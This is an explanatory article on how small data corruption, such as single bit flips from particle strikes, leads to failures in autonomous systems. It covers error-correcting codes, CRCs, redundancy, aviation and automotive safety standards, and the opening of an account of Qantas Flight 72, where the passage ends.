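# How small data corruption causes large failures in autonomous systems

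## How one wrong bit can change what a machine does

Data corruption is any unintended change to data that a computer stores or transmits. People usually notice when it damages an office document, but an autonomous system senses its surroundings and acts without waiting for a person to approve each step, so a corrupted value can go straight to a motor, a valve or a control surface. Corrupted data has contributed, or is suspected of having contributed, to accidents and breakdowns of airliners, cars, spacecraft and ordinary computers, and the amount of wrong data was often tiny compared with the damage.

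The smallest unit of data that can be corrupted is a bit, a binary digit that holds either 0 or 1. A bit flip is an unintended change from one value to the other. Its effect depends on how the program interprets the bit. The pattern 01000001 is the number 65 if a program reads it as a whole number, and the capital letter A if the program reads it as text. The same pattern might also be a label marking the next value as a speed rather than a temperature, or an address, the number of the place in memory where another item is stored. Each of the eight bits could also represent a separate on/off state, such as whether a particular valve is open, so that 01000001 means two valves are open and six are shut.

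### Why small changes need not have small effects

Changing one bit is the smallest possible change to digital data, but it can have "the most drastic consequences", the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in a 1988 talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. By contrast, small disturbances to most familiar machines have small effects. Dijkstra's examples were a pencil, which draws a slightly thicker line when pressed slightly harder, and a violinist, who plays slightly out of tune if a finger is slightly out of place.

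*Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (1992) gives a short proof that flipping a single bit must sometimes change a stored number by far more than one unit. If every flip in a store of *n* bits changed the value by at most one unit, no two values could differ by more than *n*, because at most *n* flips turn any pattern into any other. But in ordinary binary, *n* bits hold every whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With 16 bits, the values could differ by at most 16 units, yet they actually run from 0 to 65,535.

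If a number is stored as a tally, so that its value is the count of ones, a single flipped bit changes the value by exactly one. But 16 bits can then hold only the numbers 0 to 16, and a tally that reached 65,535 would need 65,535 bits. Dijkstra's "never" therefore applies only to encodings compact enough to be practical.

The proof applies to stored values that lie along a line, such as numbers, and it does not show that every program reacts abruptly to small changes in them. Many programs, such as one that averages a thousand readings, respond gradually. But a bit flip often changes a number by a large amount, and that can produce a large error in the output of even a smooth program.

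### Place value, and 4,096 extra votes

Each position in a binary number is worth twice the position to its right. From right to left, the positions are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the 13th is worth 2¹², or 4,096.

On 18 May 2003, voters in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, voted on machines that recorded each choice on a magnetic card. At 11:30 that night, a panel of experts overseeing the electronic vote learned that one candidate had more preference votes than the total number of votes for their party list, which is impossible. According to the panel's report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2003), investigators traced the discrepancy to a single polling station, fetched its ballot box and counted the cards again. The second count differed from the first by 4,096 votes and no longer showed the impossible total.

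The experts then tried to reproduce the error. They tested the memory of the polling station's PC, repeated the closing procedure and simulated votes for the candidate, but nothing went wrong and they found no hardware fault. They also read the source code and found how a flip could have gone undetected. The program set all its counters to zero in the morning, kept a copy of each card's contents during the day, and added up the votes only when the station closed. If the 13th bit of that candidate's counter flipped in between, the count would have started from 4,096 instead of zero. The program had no second count or cross-check, and none of its instructions could account for the jump. The panel concluded that a spontaneous, random inversion of one bit was "very probably" the cause.

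The Schaerbeek error is often attributed to a cosmic ray, but the panel's account doesn't mention a particle. People infer that a particle was the cause because particles are known to flip bits at random, and a single flip would leave a surplus that is an exact power of two, as 4,096 is. A memory cell with a rare electrical weakness would leave the same surplus, and a few days of tests without errors can't rule out such a weakness.

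The size of the error also helped people find it. A flip in the seventh bit would have added only 64 votes. If that had left the candidate's count below the list's total, the count would have looked possible.

### Switches, labels and addresses

Flipping one bit in a number changes its value by an amount that depends on the bit's position, but flipping a bit that means "brake released" or "test mode" reverses its meaning.

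A corrupted label leaves the value intact but misidentifies it. If a temperature of 90 is labeled as a speed, it can look valid because 90 is a reasonable speed. A flipped bit in an address sends the program to the wrong place in memory, where it reads a valid number that belongs to something else. If the program writes to that location, it destroys the data already stored there. Instructions are also made of bits, so a flip can turn one operation into another.

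The most extreme case is programmable logic, where the contents of a configuration memory determine how the circuits connect. A flipped bit there can rewire the hardware under a running program, which software designers rarely have to consider, and the change lasts until something rewrites the memory. In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) put a chip that combines ordinary processors with programmable logic into a neutron beam at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain, then scaled the results to natural conditions. They calculated that at 40,000 feet, programs running on the processors alone would average at least 148 months between failures, while an image classifier that used the programmable logic would average four months. Part of the gap arose because the programmable logic's memory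 had far more bit flips than the processors' memory.

### One wrong value in a control loop

The duration of an error can matter as much as its size. Autonomous machines sense, compute and actuate in a loop, often many times a second. For example, an imaginary drone should hold an altitude of 1,000 metres. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, and flipping the leading bit to 0 changes it to 488.

If the flip hits the latest altitude reading, the program computes that the drone is 512 metres too low and commands full climb. The drone jerks, but a twentieth of a second later a fresh reading replaces the bad one and the command returns to normal. If the same flip hits the stored target altitude instead, no sensor reading replaces it. The drone descends 512 metres and stays there, even though its sensors, software and motors are all working.

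A navigation program may keep a running estimate of position by adding each small movement to the previous estimate. One bad estimate then shifts every later one until an outside reference, such as a satellite fix, corrects it. Correcting the estimate does not undo any movement the machine has already made because of the error, and its sensors will accurately report the situation that movement created.

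Engineers have separate words for the stages of such an event. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, whether or not users can see it. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. For the drone, the fault is whatever flipped the bit, the error is the 488 in memory, and the failure is the descent. In Schaerbeek, the failure was the false total in the printed record, the error was the counter's wrong value, and the fault remains a hypothesis, which the definition allows. People often have a record of the failure, and sometimes of the error, but still have to argue about the fault.

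Whether an event is called a fault or a failure also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. An altitude sensor that sends out a wrong reading of 488 has failed. For the flight computer receiving it, the sensor's failure is an external fault. That fault can put an error into the computer's memory and then into its commands, so a flipped bit in one component can change how the whole vehicle moves.

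### Where corrupted data comes from

Particles are the most discussed cause of flipped bits. High-energy protons from deep space and the Sun strike nitrogen and oxygen atoms in the upper atmosphere, producing showers of other particles, including neutrons. A neutron has no electric charge, so it cannot disturb a circuit directly, but occasionally one hits the nucleus of an atom inside a chip and knocks out charged fragments. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) describes how charged particles deposit charge in a memory cell directly, while neutrons do so through these fragments. If enough charge collects at a sensitive point, the cell switches to its opposite state.

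In a single event upset, one energetic particle flips a bit without damaging the chip. The cell works as before once the correct value is written back. A single particle can also flip several cells, and the error-correcting codes in many memories (extra stored bits for finding and repairing wrong ones) may then fail. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging can also cause upsets, wherever the chip is.

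Corruption also has causes other than radiation. A chip that has aged, or that was barely within tolerance when it was made, may give wrong values when it gets hot or its supply voltage dips. Electrical noise on a cable can alter a message in transit. Even when the hardware works correctly, software can compute a wrong address and write a valid value over unrelated data. A power cut or a botched installation can leave a file half written, empty or missing, so that much of the data is wrong even though no bit has flipped.

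Faults also differ in how they persist. A transient fault, such as a particle strike, happens once and is gone. An intermittent fault comes and goes because some weakness remains, such as a cell that misreads only when warm. A permanent fault stays until somebody repairs or replaces the part. These categories overlap in practice. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to cover both transient physical faults and software bugs that nobody can reproduce at will, because the two look so alike from outside. The Schaerbeek investigators also had difficulty telling them apart.

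An error can last much longer than the fault that caused it. A particle passes through a chip in an instant, but the wrong bit it leaves behind can stay in memory for months.

### How often it happens, and why altitude matters

Memory error rates vary so much with the hardware that a figure means little without its conditions. *RangeGuard* (2026), a proposal for protecting the memory that neural networks use, cites two large field studies. Across 100,000 ByteDance servers with DDR4, a common type of server memory, the average over eight months was 0.07 errors per device per month. Across 15,000 specialised accelerators at Huawei with HBM2, a stacked high-bandwidth memory, the average over two years was 35. This 500-fold gap is hard to interpret because the workloads differed and one permanent defect in high-bandwidth memory can produce a long run of errors. The averages also don't separate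 particle strikes from other causes.

To isolate the effect of neutrons, researchers put a chip in a neutron beam and divide the number of upsets by the number of neutrons that hit each square centimetre. They multiply the result, the chip's sensitivity, by the natural flow of neutrons to estimate how often upsets would occur in use. In New York City at sea level, that flow is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. At that rate, Agiakatsikas and colleagues calculated one upset every 904 months, or about 75 years, for the programmable logic memory in their chip. A thousand such chips would together have about one a month. At 40,000 feet, on a route above 60 degrees latitude, the flow is roughly 500 times as great, and the memory in a single chip would have an upset every 1.8 months.

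The atmosphere accounts for most of this difference. It absorbs much of the shower before the particles reach the ground, and an airliner at cruising height flies above most of the air. Latitude also matters because the Earth's magnetic field deflects fewer incoming particles near the poles.

Dyer, Ryden and colleagues (2026), in *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, cite a 1996 experiment by the manufacturer Saab that recorded one upset every 200 flight hours in a 4-megabit memory. At that rate, a gigabyte of such memory would have about ten upsets per hour. Of the recorded upsets, 2% involved more than one bit. The paper also mentions an autopilot that developed faults every 200 flight hours. Its designers changed it after the fault rate proved to vary with altitude and latitude.

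Solar storms raise the rate of bit flips for a few hours. The University of Surrey estimated a rate of up to about 60 flips per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the storm of 11 November 2025. For a storm like that of February 1956, the largest on record, Dyer and colleagues give a rate of about 4,200.

It is less clear whether newer electronics are more vulnerable to particles. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, told Astronomy, in *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), that particles can more easily penetrate and upset smaller, lighter modern avionics. But the chipmaker AMD tested the chip that Agiakatsikas and colleagues later used and found that each bit of its configuration memory was about 20 times less sensitive than in an earlier generation with larger features. Sensitivity per bit can fall while the number of bits in a machine grows, so we can't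 predict from either observation how a given aircraft will fare.

### Why most flips do nothing

Most bit flips do not matter, which is why aircraft can fly despite ten upsets per gigabyte-hour. Much of a memory holds nothing that the current task needs, and a flip in an unused part of a circuit does not change the output. A program may also overwrite the bad value before reading it. If the drone's bit had flipped a moment after the program used the altitude reading, the next reading would have replaced the bad value. Even when a program reads a wrong value, the result may be the same. For example, a test for whether the drone is above 500 metres gives the same answer for 1,000 and 1,008. Machines with duplicate units can also take a vote and discard a result that differs from the rest.

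The image classifier tested in the neutron beam gives a rough idea of how often an upset causes harm. At 40,000 feet, its programmable logic would take an upset every 1.8 months and the program would fail every four months, so roughly half the upsets would have no visible effect. Many of the failures produced slightly wrong numbers but left the classification correct. Excluding those, Agiakatsikas and colleagues estimated 87 months between failures, or about one harmful upset in fifty.

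An error that has had no effect so far can still cause a failure later. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent while it is undetected. For example, an error in a table that a program reads only during an emergency can go unnoticed until then. They also note that a redundant system can keep outvoting a faulty unit without reporting it. The output stays correct, but the system has less protection against further faults, and its operators may learn of the first fault only when a second one occurs.

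## How engineers detect and tolerate corrupted data

A drone's altitude reading of 488 could be correct or the result of a flipped bit, and the number alone doesn't show which. To detect corruption, a machine needs something to compare the value with, such as extra bits, a second copy, a repeated calculation or a limit on what is physically possible. Every comparison misses some errors. When no check reports the corruption, the system keeps using the wrong value. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

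### Parity

The simplest check is a parity bit. The memory adds one bit to each group of bits it stores, chosen to make the total number of ones even. The four bits 1011 contain three ones, so their parity bit is 1. If the memory later reads back an odd number of ones, at least one bit has changed.

Parity detects any odd number of flipped bits but misses an even number, because the flips cancel out. It also doesn't show which bit changed, so the machine can't repair the value. According to *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report* (Mutuel, 2016), a survey for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a processor usually responds by discarding the instructions in progress and restarting from the last completed one, or by rebooting. The data are lost unless another copy exists.

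### Finding the wrong bit

In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a way to arrange several parity bits so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the wrong bit. His codes are the basis of most error-correcting codes (ECC) in computer memory. The smallest useful one, Hamming (7,4), uses seven bits to store four bits of data.

The stored word has seven positions, numbered 1 to 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits, and the other four hold data. Every position number is a sum of 1s, 2s and 4s, each used at most once (6 is 4 + 2), and each parity bit covers the positions whose sum includes its own number. To store the number 11, or 1011 in binary, the memory puts 1, 0, 1 and 1 into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. It then sets each parity bit so that the positions it covers, including its own, contain an even number of 1s. This makes the parity bits 0, 1 and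 0, and the stored word 0110011.

If a particle flips the bit in position 6, the word becomes 0110001. When the memory controller reads the word, it counts the ones in each group again.

| Check | Positions covered | Bits as stored | Bits after the flip | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | even |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | odd |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | odd |

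Checks 2 and 4 fail, so the sum of the failed checks' numbers, called the syndrome, is 2 + 4 = 6. This is the position of the flipped bit, so the controller flips it back and recovers 1011. A syndrome of 0 would mean no error. Three checks have eight possible outcomes, one for each of the seven positions and one for no error.

Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. Seven check bits can identify any of 127 positions, more than enough for 64 data bits, so the overhead falls from three check bits per four data bits to about one per nine.

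### Why three flips can look like one

Hamming (7,4) miscorrects a word when two of its bits flip. If positions 5 and 6 both change, checks 1 and 2 fail, the syndrome is 3, and the controller flips position 3, which was correct. The word now has three wrong bits, and the program reads 5 instead of 11.

An extra parity bit covering the whole word lets the memory controller distinguish one flipped bit from two. A single flip makes the total number of ones odd, and the syndrome, the combined result of the other parity checks, gives its position. Two flips leave the total even but make the syndrome nonzero, a combination no single flip can produce, so the controller reports an error it cannot repair. Engineers call this single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting memory. Servers commonly use it in 72-bit words: 64 bits for data, seven for the position and one for the overall parity.

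Three flips defeat this scheme. If positions 3, 5 and 7 of the stored word flip, the total is odd again. Only check 1 fails, so the syndrome is 1. A single flip in position 1 would have produced the same readings, so the controller flips position 1. The result, 1100110, passes every check. The program receives 6 instead of 11, and the memory's log shows one corrected error.

This happens because valid words in the extended code differ from each other in at least four bits. Three flips can therefore leave a word one flip away from a different valid word, and the correction then makes that last flip. In the eight-bit version, every possible set of three flips is miscorrected this way. In 72-bit memory, the controller reports some sets as errors because they match no single flip, but in the usual layouts it miscorrects more than half.

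Three independent flips in one 72-bit word are extremely unlikely, so a triple error more likely comes from one particle that upsets several neighbouring cells. Chip designers guard against this by interleaving, which means assigning physically adjacent cells to different words. A particle that flips three adjacent cells then leaves one repairable error in each of three words. Mutuel notes that interleaving adds delay, sometimes too much for very fast memories.

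### Scrubbing

Correcting a word as the program reads it does not necessarily repair the stored copy, and a program may not read some words for months. A second bit can then flip in a word that already has one flipped bit. Scrubbing prevents this build-up by having a background task read through the whole memory, correct each word and write it back.

At the rate of about ten upsets per gigabyte-hour from the previous section, a gigabyte would collect 10,000 flips in 1,000 flight hours, scattered over 125 million words. If nothing rewrote those words, the chance that at least two flips shared a word would be about one in three. Scrubbing once an hour cuts that chance to about one in 2,500. Scrubbing doesn't help when flips in the same word arrive together, and if the code has miscorrected a triple error, scrubbing writes the wrong value back with valid check bits.

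Scrubbing is especially important for the configuration memory of programmable logic, where a flipped bit can change the circuit itself. But according to Mutuel, an error may already have spread through the circuit by the time the scrubber repairs the bit that caused it. She recommends protecting feedback and decision paths in particular, so that a brief fault can't push the device into an unintended mode.

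Error-correcting memory can also count the errors it corrects. The Cassini spacecraft reported about 280 corrected single-bit errors a day in its recorders. The count rose more than fourfold on one day in November 1997, during a burst of solar particles. Some newer memory chips correct errors internally without reporting them, so operators can't see how much of the protection is already in use.

### Cyclic redundancy checks

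A machine usually only has to detect that a message or file has changed, because it can request the message again or reload the file. A checksum, a short number computed from the data and compared later, is enough for this. The simplest kind adds up all the bytes, but it can't detect that two bytes have swapped places.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) uses the remainder of a division instead. The sender treats the message as a binary number and divides it by a fixed pattern, subtracting without borrowing, so that two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1. For the message 1101 and the divisor 1011, the sender appends three zeros, divides 1101000 by 1011 and gets the remainder 001, which replaces the zeros. The transmitted word, 1101001, is exactly divisible by 1011. If the second bit flips in transit, the receiver divides 1001001 by 1011, gets the remainder 111 and rejects the message.

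With a well-chosen divisor, a 16-bit CRC detects every single-bit error and every burst of damage up to 16 bits long. This suits cables, where electrical noise tends to corrupt neighbouring bits. Longer random damage goes undetected about once in 65,536 times, or once in 4.3 billion with a 32-bit CRC. These odds don't apply to damage that isn't random, such as when a block and its checksum are both overwritten with zeros. In the plain form of the calculation, a block of zeros has a CRC of zero, so the erased block passes. Practical versions prevent this by starting the calculation from a nonzero value.

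A matching CRC shows only that the data have not changed since the CRC was computed. An old message that arrives twice still has a matching CRC, and so does a file that was wrong from the start.

### The stretch a check protects

A CRC protects data only from when the sender computes it to when the receiver tests it. Suppose a drone's altitude sensor measures 1,000 metres, stores the number, computes a CRC and sends both to the flight computer. The flight computer tests the CRC, discards it and copies the altitude into memory for the control program. If a bit flips on the cable, the test detects the error. If a bit flip in the sensor changes the stored altitude to 488 before the sensor computes the CRC, the CRC will be correct for 488 and the test will pass. If a bit flips in the flight computer after the test, the error goes undetected because nothing checks the altitude again.

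Engineers try to compute checksums as early as possible and test them as late as possible, ideally just before the system uses the data. If the program in the Schaerbeek election had computed a checksum when it zeroed its counters in the morning and tested it just before adding up the votes, the test would have exposed a stray 4,096 in a counter.

When a program converts feet to metres or averages ten readings, the result needs a new checksum, and neither the old checksum nor the new one can detect an error made during the arithmetic. For a few operations, including matrix multiplication, a program can carry a checksum through the arithmetic. Daniels (2026) points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that error-correcting memory (ECC) also does not protect data once they are in the processor's registers or cache, the small, fast stores that hold data during calculation. Many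 processors have separate codes to protect the cache, but the circuits that do the arithmetic usually need another kind of protection.

### Voting among three units

Triple modular redundancy protects calculations as well as stored data. Three units do the same computation, and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them share, so one unit can fail in any way without changing the result.

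The improvement follows from a short calculation. Let *r* be the probability that one unit works correctly for a whole mission, and assume that the units fail independently and the voter never fails. All three work with probability *r*³. Exactly two work with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), because any one of the three may be the one that fails. The system works in either case, so its reliability is

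*R* = *r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³.

For *r* = 0.99, this gives 2.9403 − 1.9406 = 0.9997, so the probability of failure falls from 1% to about 0.03%, a factor of more than 30. At *r* = 0.5, three units are no better than one, and below that they are worse, because at least two of the three units are more likely than not to fail. Voting works well when the mission is short enough that the units stay reliable throughout, or when somebody repairs or resets a failed unit before a second one fails.

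The voter can also fail. If it works with probability 0.999, the system's failure probability rises to about 0.13%, and most of that comes from the voter. Designers can use three voters, one for each copy of the next stage, though this requires more hardware.

### When three units fail together

The units' independence is the assumption that most often proves false. Suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once. With *r* = 0.99, that shared cause alone makes the system fail 0.1% of the time, over three times the 0.03% calculated from the formula.

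Voting among three redundant units can miss an error that all three share. If the units run identical programs on the same input, a software fault gives all three the same wrong answer, and the vote is unanimous. Some designers have separate teams write different programs for the same job, but the teams can misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Voting also fails when all three units read the same corrupted table or faulty sensor, because each calculates correctly from the same wrong number.

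A unit can also fail inconsistently, sending different values to different neighbours. The healthy units then receive conflicting data from the faulty one. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who works on system safety, wrote in an exchange with Daniels (2025), *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, that algorithms which reliably resolve such faults need a lot of computation, although some network designs make the faults rarer.

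Radiation normally fits the formula well because a single particle hits a single unit. However, Mutuel writes that extreme solar flares are the one kind of radiation event that might seriously affect redundancy across separate equipment. The safety analysis she describes assumes normal radiation levels and leaves solar storms to flight operations, which can, for example, route aircraft away from high latitudes.

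Redundancy can be lost while a chip is being designed. Chip-design software removes duplicate circuits to save space, and Mutuel warns that it can alter copies an engineer added on purpose. Ordinary tests may not reveal the loss of a copy, because two good copies out of three still produce the right answer.

### Defences in software

Engineers can apply the same ideas to individual values in software. In the early 2000s Dewi Daniels helped write the Airbus A380's landing gear software. The system already had redundant channels, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also required protection against upsets in the software itself. The developers used a hazard analysis to find the critical data and kept three copies of each critical value, one of them inverted, with every 0 stored as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. When one copy was inconsistent with the other two, the software restored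 it from one of them.

Storing one of three copies with its bits inverted helps detect faults that change every copy in the same way. If a fault fills a stretch of memory with zeros, three ordinary copies would all read as zero and still agree. An inverted copy full of zeros would instead represent a value with every bit set to 1, so the program can detect the mismatch. The program still needs a rule other than a simple majority vote to decide what to do next, because the majority would choose zero. Like any stored check, the copies do not help if the value was already wrong when the program saved it.

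The A380 software counted data corruptions and stored the total in memory that survives a power cut. Daniels has not seen the totals but suspects that upsets are common at cruising altitude. He also suspects, without inside knowledge, that a software change made to the Airbus A320 before its 2025 recall lacked protection against corruption.

Plausibility checks detect corrupted data without extra copies by testing whether a value is in a possible range, has changed at a possible rate and agrees with other measurements. The imaginary drone's false altitude of 488 metres passes a range check because drones can fly at that height. But a fall from 1,000 to 488 metres between two readings a twentieth of a second apart implies a speed of about 10,000 metres per second, so a rate check rejects it. A bit flip that changed the altitude by one metre might pass both checks, but it would do little harm.

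The stored target altitude is harder to protect with physical limits, because an operator may legitimately change it from 1,000 to 488 metres in an instant. Engineers need copies or a checksum to detect an error in it. Tight limits may also make the program reject a true reading in the unusual situation where the machine most needs it.

Some failures stop the program instead of corrupting its results. According to Mutuel, the most common loss of function that particles cause in microprocessors is an unintended instruction to halt. A watchdog timer detects this. It counts down and resets the computer if it reaches zero, and working software restarts it at regular intervals to prevent that. The timer doesn't detect a program that runs on schedule with wrong numbers. If only one of several tasks restarts the timer, it also fails to detect that the others have stopped.

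A reset clears errors in working memory by restarting the computer from stored data. The machine has no working computer during the reset, which is more dangerous for an aircraft on approach than for a parked car. If the stored data are corrupt, the computer restarts with the same error and may fail and reset repeatedly.

Running a calculation twice and comparing the results catches a temporary fault that affects only one run. It doesn't catch a wrong input or a permanent defect that corrupts both runs in the same way, and it doubles the computing time.

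Ordinary programming habits also help software tolerate corrupted data. If a loop stops when its counter is 10 or more, instead of exactly 10, it will still end when a bit flip changes the counter from 9 to 13. A program can also check that an address is in the expected area of memory before writing there, and regularly rewrite its hardware settings in case one has changed.

### Testing the defences

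Errors are too rare in normal use for engineers to wait for them, so engineers cause errors deliberately, a method called fault injection. A tester runs the system without errors and records the output, then repeats the run, flips a chosen bit at a chosen moment, and compares the two outputs. The flip may have no effect, a check may catch it, the program may crash or hang, or the program may deliver a wrong output with no warning. Testers repeat this thousands of times to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

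Testers need to inject many errors because most flips are harmless. Mutuel reports that it takes 10 to 100 upsets, on average, to cause one functional failure. Testers also need many trials to draw a conclusion from a test with no failures. If 3,000 random injections produce no failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one flip in 1,000 causes one. This result applies only to the kind of error injected. Testing single flips in main memory doesn't show how the system handles a mislabelled message, a missing file or two flips at once.

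Injecting faults by software or simulation is cheap, but Mutuel notes that its value depends on whether it can reach all the critical points in a circuit. The most demanding test she describes exposes a complete avionics unit to a beam of neutrons or protons while it runs with a flight simulator. The beam reaches circuits that no software tool can, and the simulator shows whether an upset would have changed the aircraft's motion.

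### What protection costs

Every defence against corrupted data requires extra storage, time, circuitry or equipment. Error correction in 72-bit memory needs 12.5% more storage than the data alone, and three copies of a value take three times the space. An error-checking code delays each read if the processor must wait for the check to finish before using the data. Mutuel puts the extra circuit area at 100% for duplicated logic and 200% for triplicated logic, and the added circuits need power and produce heat. Three separate flight computers also need three sets of housings and cables, which add weight.

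Many spacecraft carry radiation-hardened chips, which prevent some upsets. Daniels explains that airliners don't use them because they are bigger, heavier and slower, and use more power. Mutuel thinks no single strategy is best, because every technique has drawbacks and none covers all the effects of particles. Designers therefore have to choose which data and circuits to protect, and regulators and standards bodies try to make that choice less arbitrary.

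### Aviation guidance

In its safety bulletin *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021), EASA asks manufacturers to address the effects of single particles adequately and ensure that any consequences for the aircraft are acceptable. For the method, it refers them to certification memorandum CM-AS-004, which covers how to treat these effects throughout the design process. EASA issued the memorandum in January 2018 to replace a shorter section in older hardware guidance.

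The older text from EASA described a top-down analysis by the aircraft maker and a bottom-up analysis by each supplier. The aircraft maker assesses what an upset could do to the whole aircraft and sets design rules for its suppliers. Each supplier identifies the faults that particles could cause in each component and shows where the design contains them.

Mutuel's survey, which predates the 2018 memorandum, shows how such an analysis can reach a yes-or-no answer for equipment that could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous failure. If the rate of errors from particles is less than a tenth of the equipment's failure rate from other causes, the analyst may treat it as negligible. Otherwise, the combined rate must meet the aircraft's safety target, or the designers must change something. Mutuel also asks for more rigorous estimates, such as tests, when no crew member can step in, as is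 normal for an autonomous machine.

DO-178C is the main aviation standard for software. Its companion document, DO-248C, contains answers to common questions and discussion papers, which clarify the standard according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Discussion paper 21 covers single event upsets. According to Daniels's summary, it lists common protections, including parity, CRCs, Hamming codes, watchdogs, voting and triple copies of critical values. It also suggests further practices where appropriate, such as repeating calculations and avoiding tests for exact equality. These are options to choose from, and the developer still has to identify which values are critical.

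People disagree about how far regulations require protection against upsets. Daniels wrote in 2025 that the FAA and EASA had long required avionics to mitigate them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in *Single event effect general risk to avionics* that there had been no specific certification requirements for these effects and, until recently, no formal guidance. Both accounts can be right, because general rules limit how often an aircraft system may fail dangerously, whatever the cause. A regulator can demand protection under those rules, as EASA did for the A380, even if no rule mentions particles.

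### What the car standard adds

ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, sets numerical targets for how much the protections must catch. It grades each hazard from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. For hardware behind a level D hazard, such as unintended full braking at speed might be, the 2018 edition sets three main targets:

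- Single faults that could lead directly to the hazard may make up no more than 1% of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware.
- Of the remaining failure rate, no more than 10% may come from faults that stay hidden and would become dangerous only in combination with another fault.
- Random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million operating hours.

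The limit on hidden faults addresses cases where a redundant system keeps outvoting a broken unit without reporting the fault. To meet the limit, a car has to test its own protections, for instance by checking at start-up that the error-correcting circuit still works.

The standard also rates individual techniques by the share of faults they typically detect, with low coverage (about 60%) for a parity bit on memory and high coverage (about 99%) for a suitable error-correcting code. For messages between computers, it lists loss, delay, repetition and wrong order as faults to consider alongside corruption, which is why car makers often combine a CRC with a message counter and a time limit. Whatever the protection, the car must detect a fault and reach a safe condition before the fault can cause a hazardous event. If a stuck brake command could cause a collision within a fifth of a second, a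 memory test that takes a minute is too slow to prevent it.

For the two strictest levels, ISO 26262 highly recommends fault injection to check that the hardware protections work as claimed. The percentages still depend on estimated failure rates for each component, and a wrong estimate can make a design look compliant when it isn't.

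## Qantas Flight 72: mislabelled sensor data and two dives

An Airbus A330 carries three independent units that measure its motion, and three main flight control computers that compare their readings. On 7 October 2008, one of the units on Qantas Flight 72 began sending wrong values. The other two units worked normally, yet the computers twice acted on a wrong value and pushed the aircraft's nose down. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of a three-year investigation by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how the computers came to act on the wrong values, but nobody has established what made the unit send them.

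### The flight

The aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear weather. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 started sending bad data. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control. The speed and altitude on his display fluctuated. The crew heard warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast, but there was no other sign of either. So the captain flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments.

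At 12:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before climbing back. During the dive, it briefly accelerated downward faster than a falling object, which threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened.

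A second, milder dive began at 12:45:08, and the aircraft descended 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 13:32. The count of 119 injured is a minimum because investigators had no injury information for 135 passengers, according to the ATSB's interim report *In-flight upset* (2009).

### What the units measure

Each of the three units is an air data inertial reference unit, which combines two instruments in one box. The air data part uses sensors on the outside of the aircraft to measure quantities such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. The inertial part uses internal motion sensors to track the aircraft's position, orientation and ground speed.

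The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An A330 usually cruises at 2 or 3 degrees. If the angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they detect a dangerously high angle. A falsely high reading can therefore make them put an aircraft that is flying normally into a dive.

The failure affected the two parts of unit 1 differently. The inertial part updates running estimates, so its errors persisted. Its groundspeed figure drifted up to 1,000 knots and mostly stayed there. The unit marked most of this data as invalid, so other systems could ignore it. The air data part takes a fresh measurement each time, so its values were correct except for brief spikes. However, the unit marked most of those spikes as valid. The flight data recorder captured more than 40 spikes in angle of attack,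 though it stored only one in every 16 values the unit sent.

### An altitude read as an angle

The units send each value in a 32-bit word. Eight bits form a label identifying the quantity, and 19 bits are available for its value. The other five identify the source or destination, mark the data as valid or invalid, and provide a parity check.

ALPA Japan, a pilots' association, gives the example of a 37,012-foot altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The ATSB's description of the data word confirms how the bits of the two values correspond. Bit 27, for example, represents 32,768 feet in an altitude and 45 degrees in an angle of attack.

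| Bit number | 27 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content at 37,012 feet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth as altitude (feet) | 32,768 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 | 256 |
| Worth as angle (degrees) | 45 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 5.625 | 2.813 | 1.406 | 0.703 | 0.352 |

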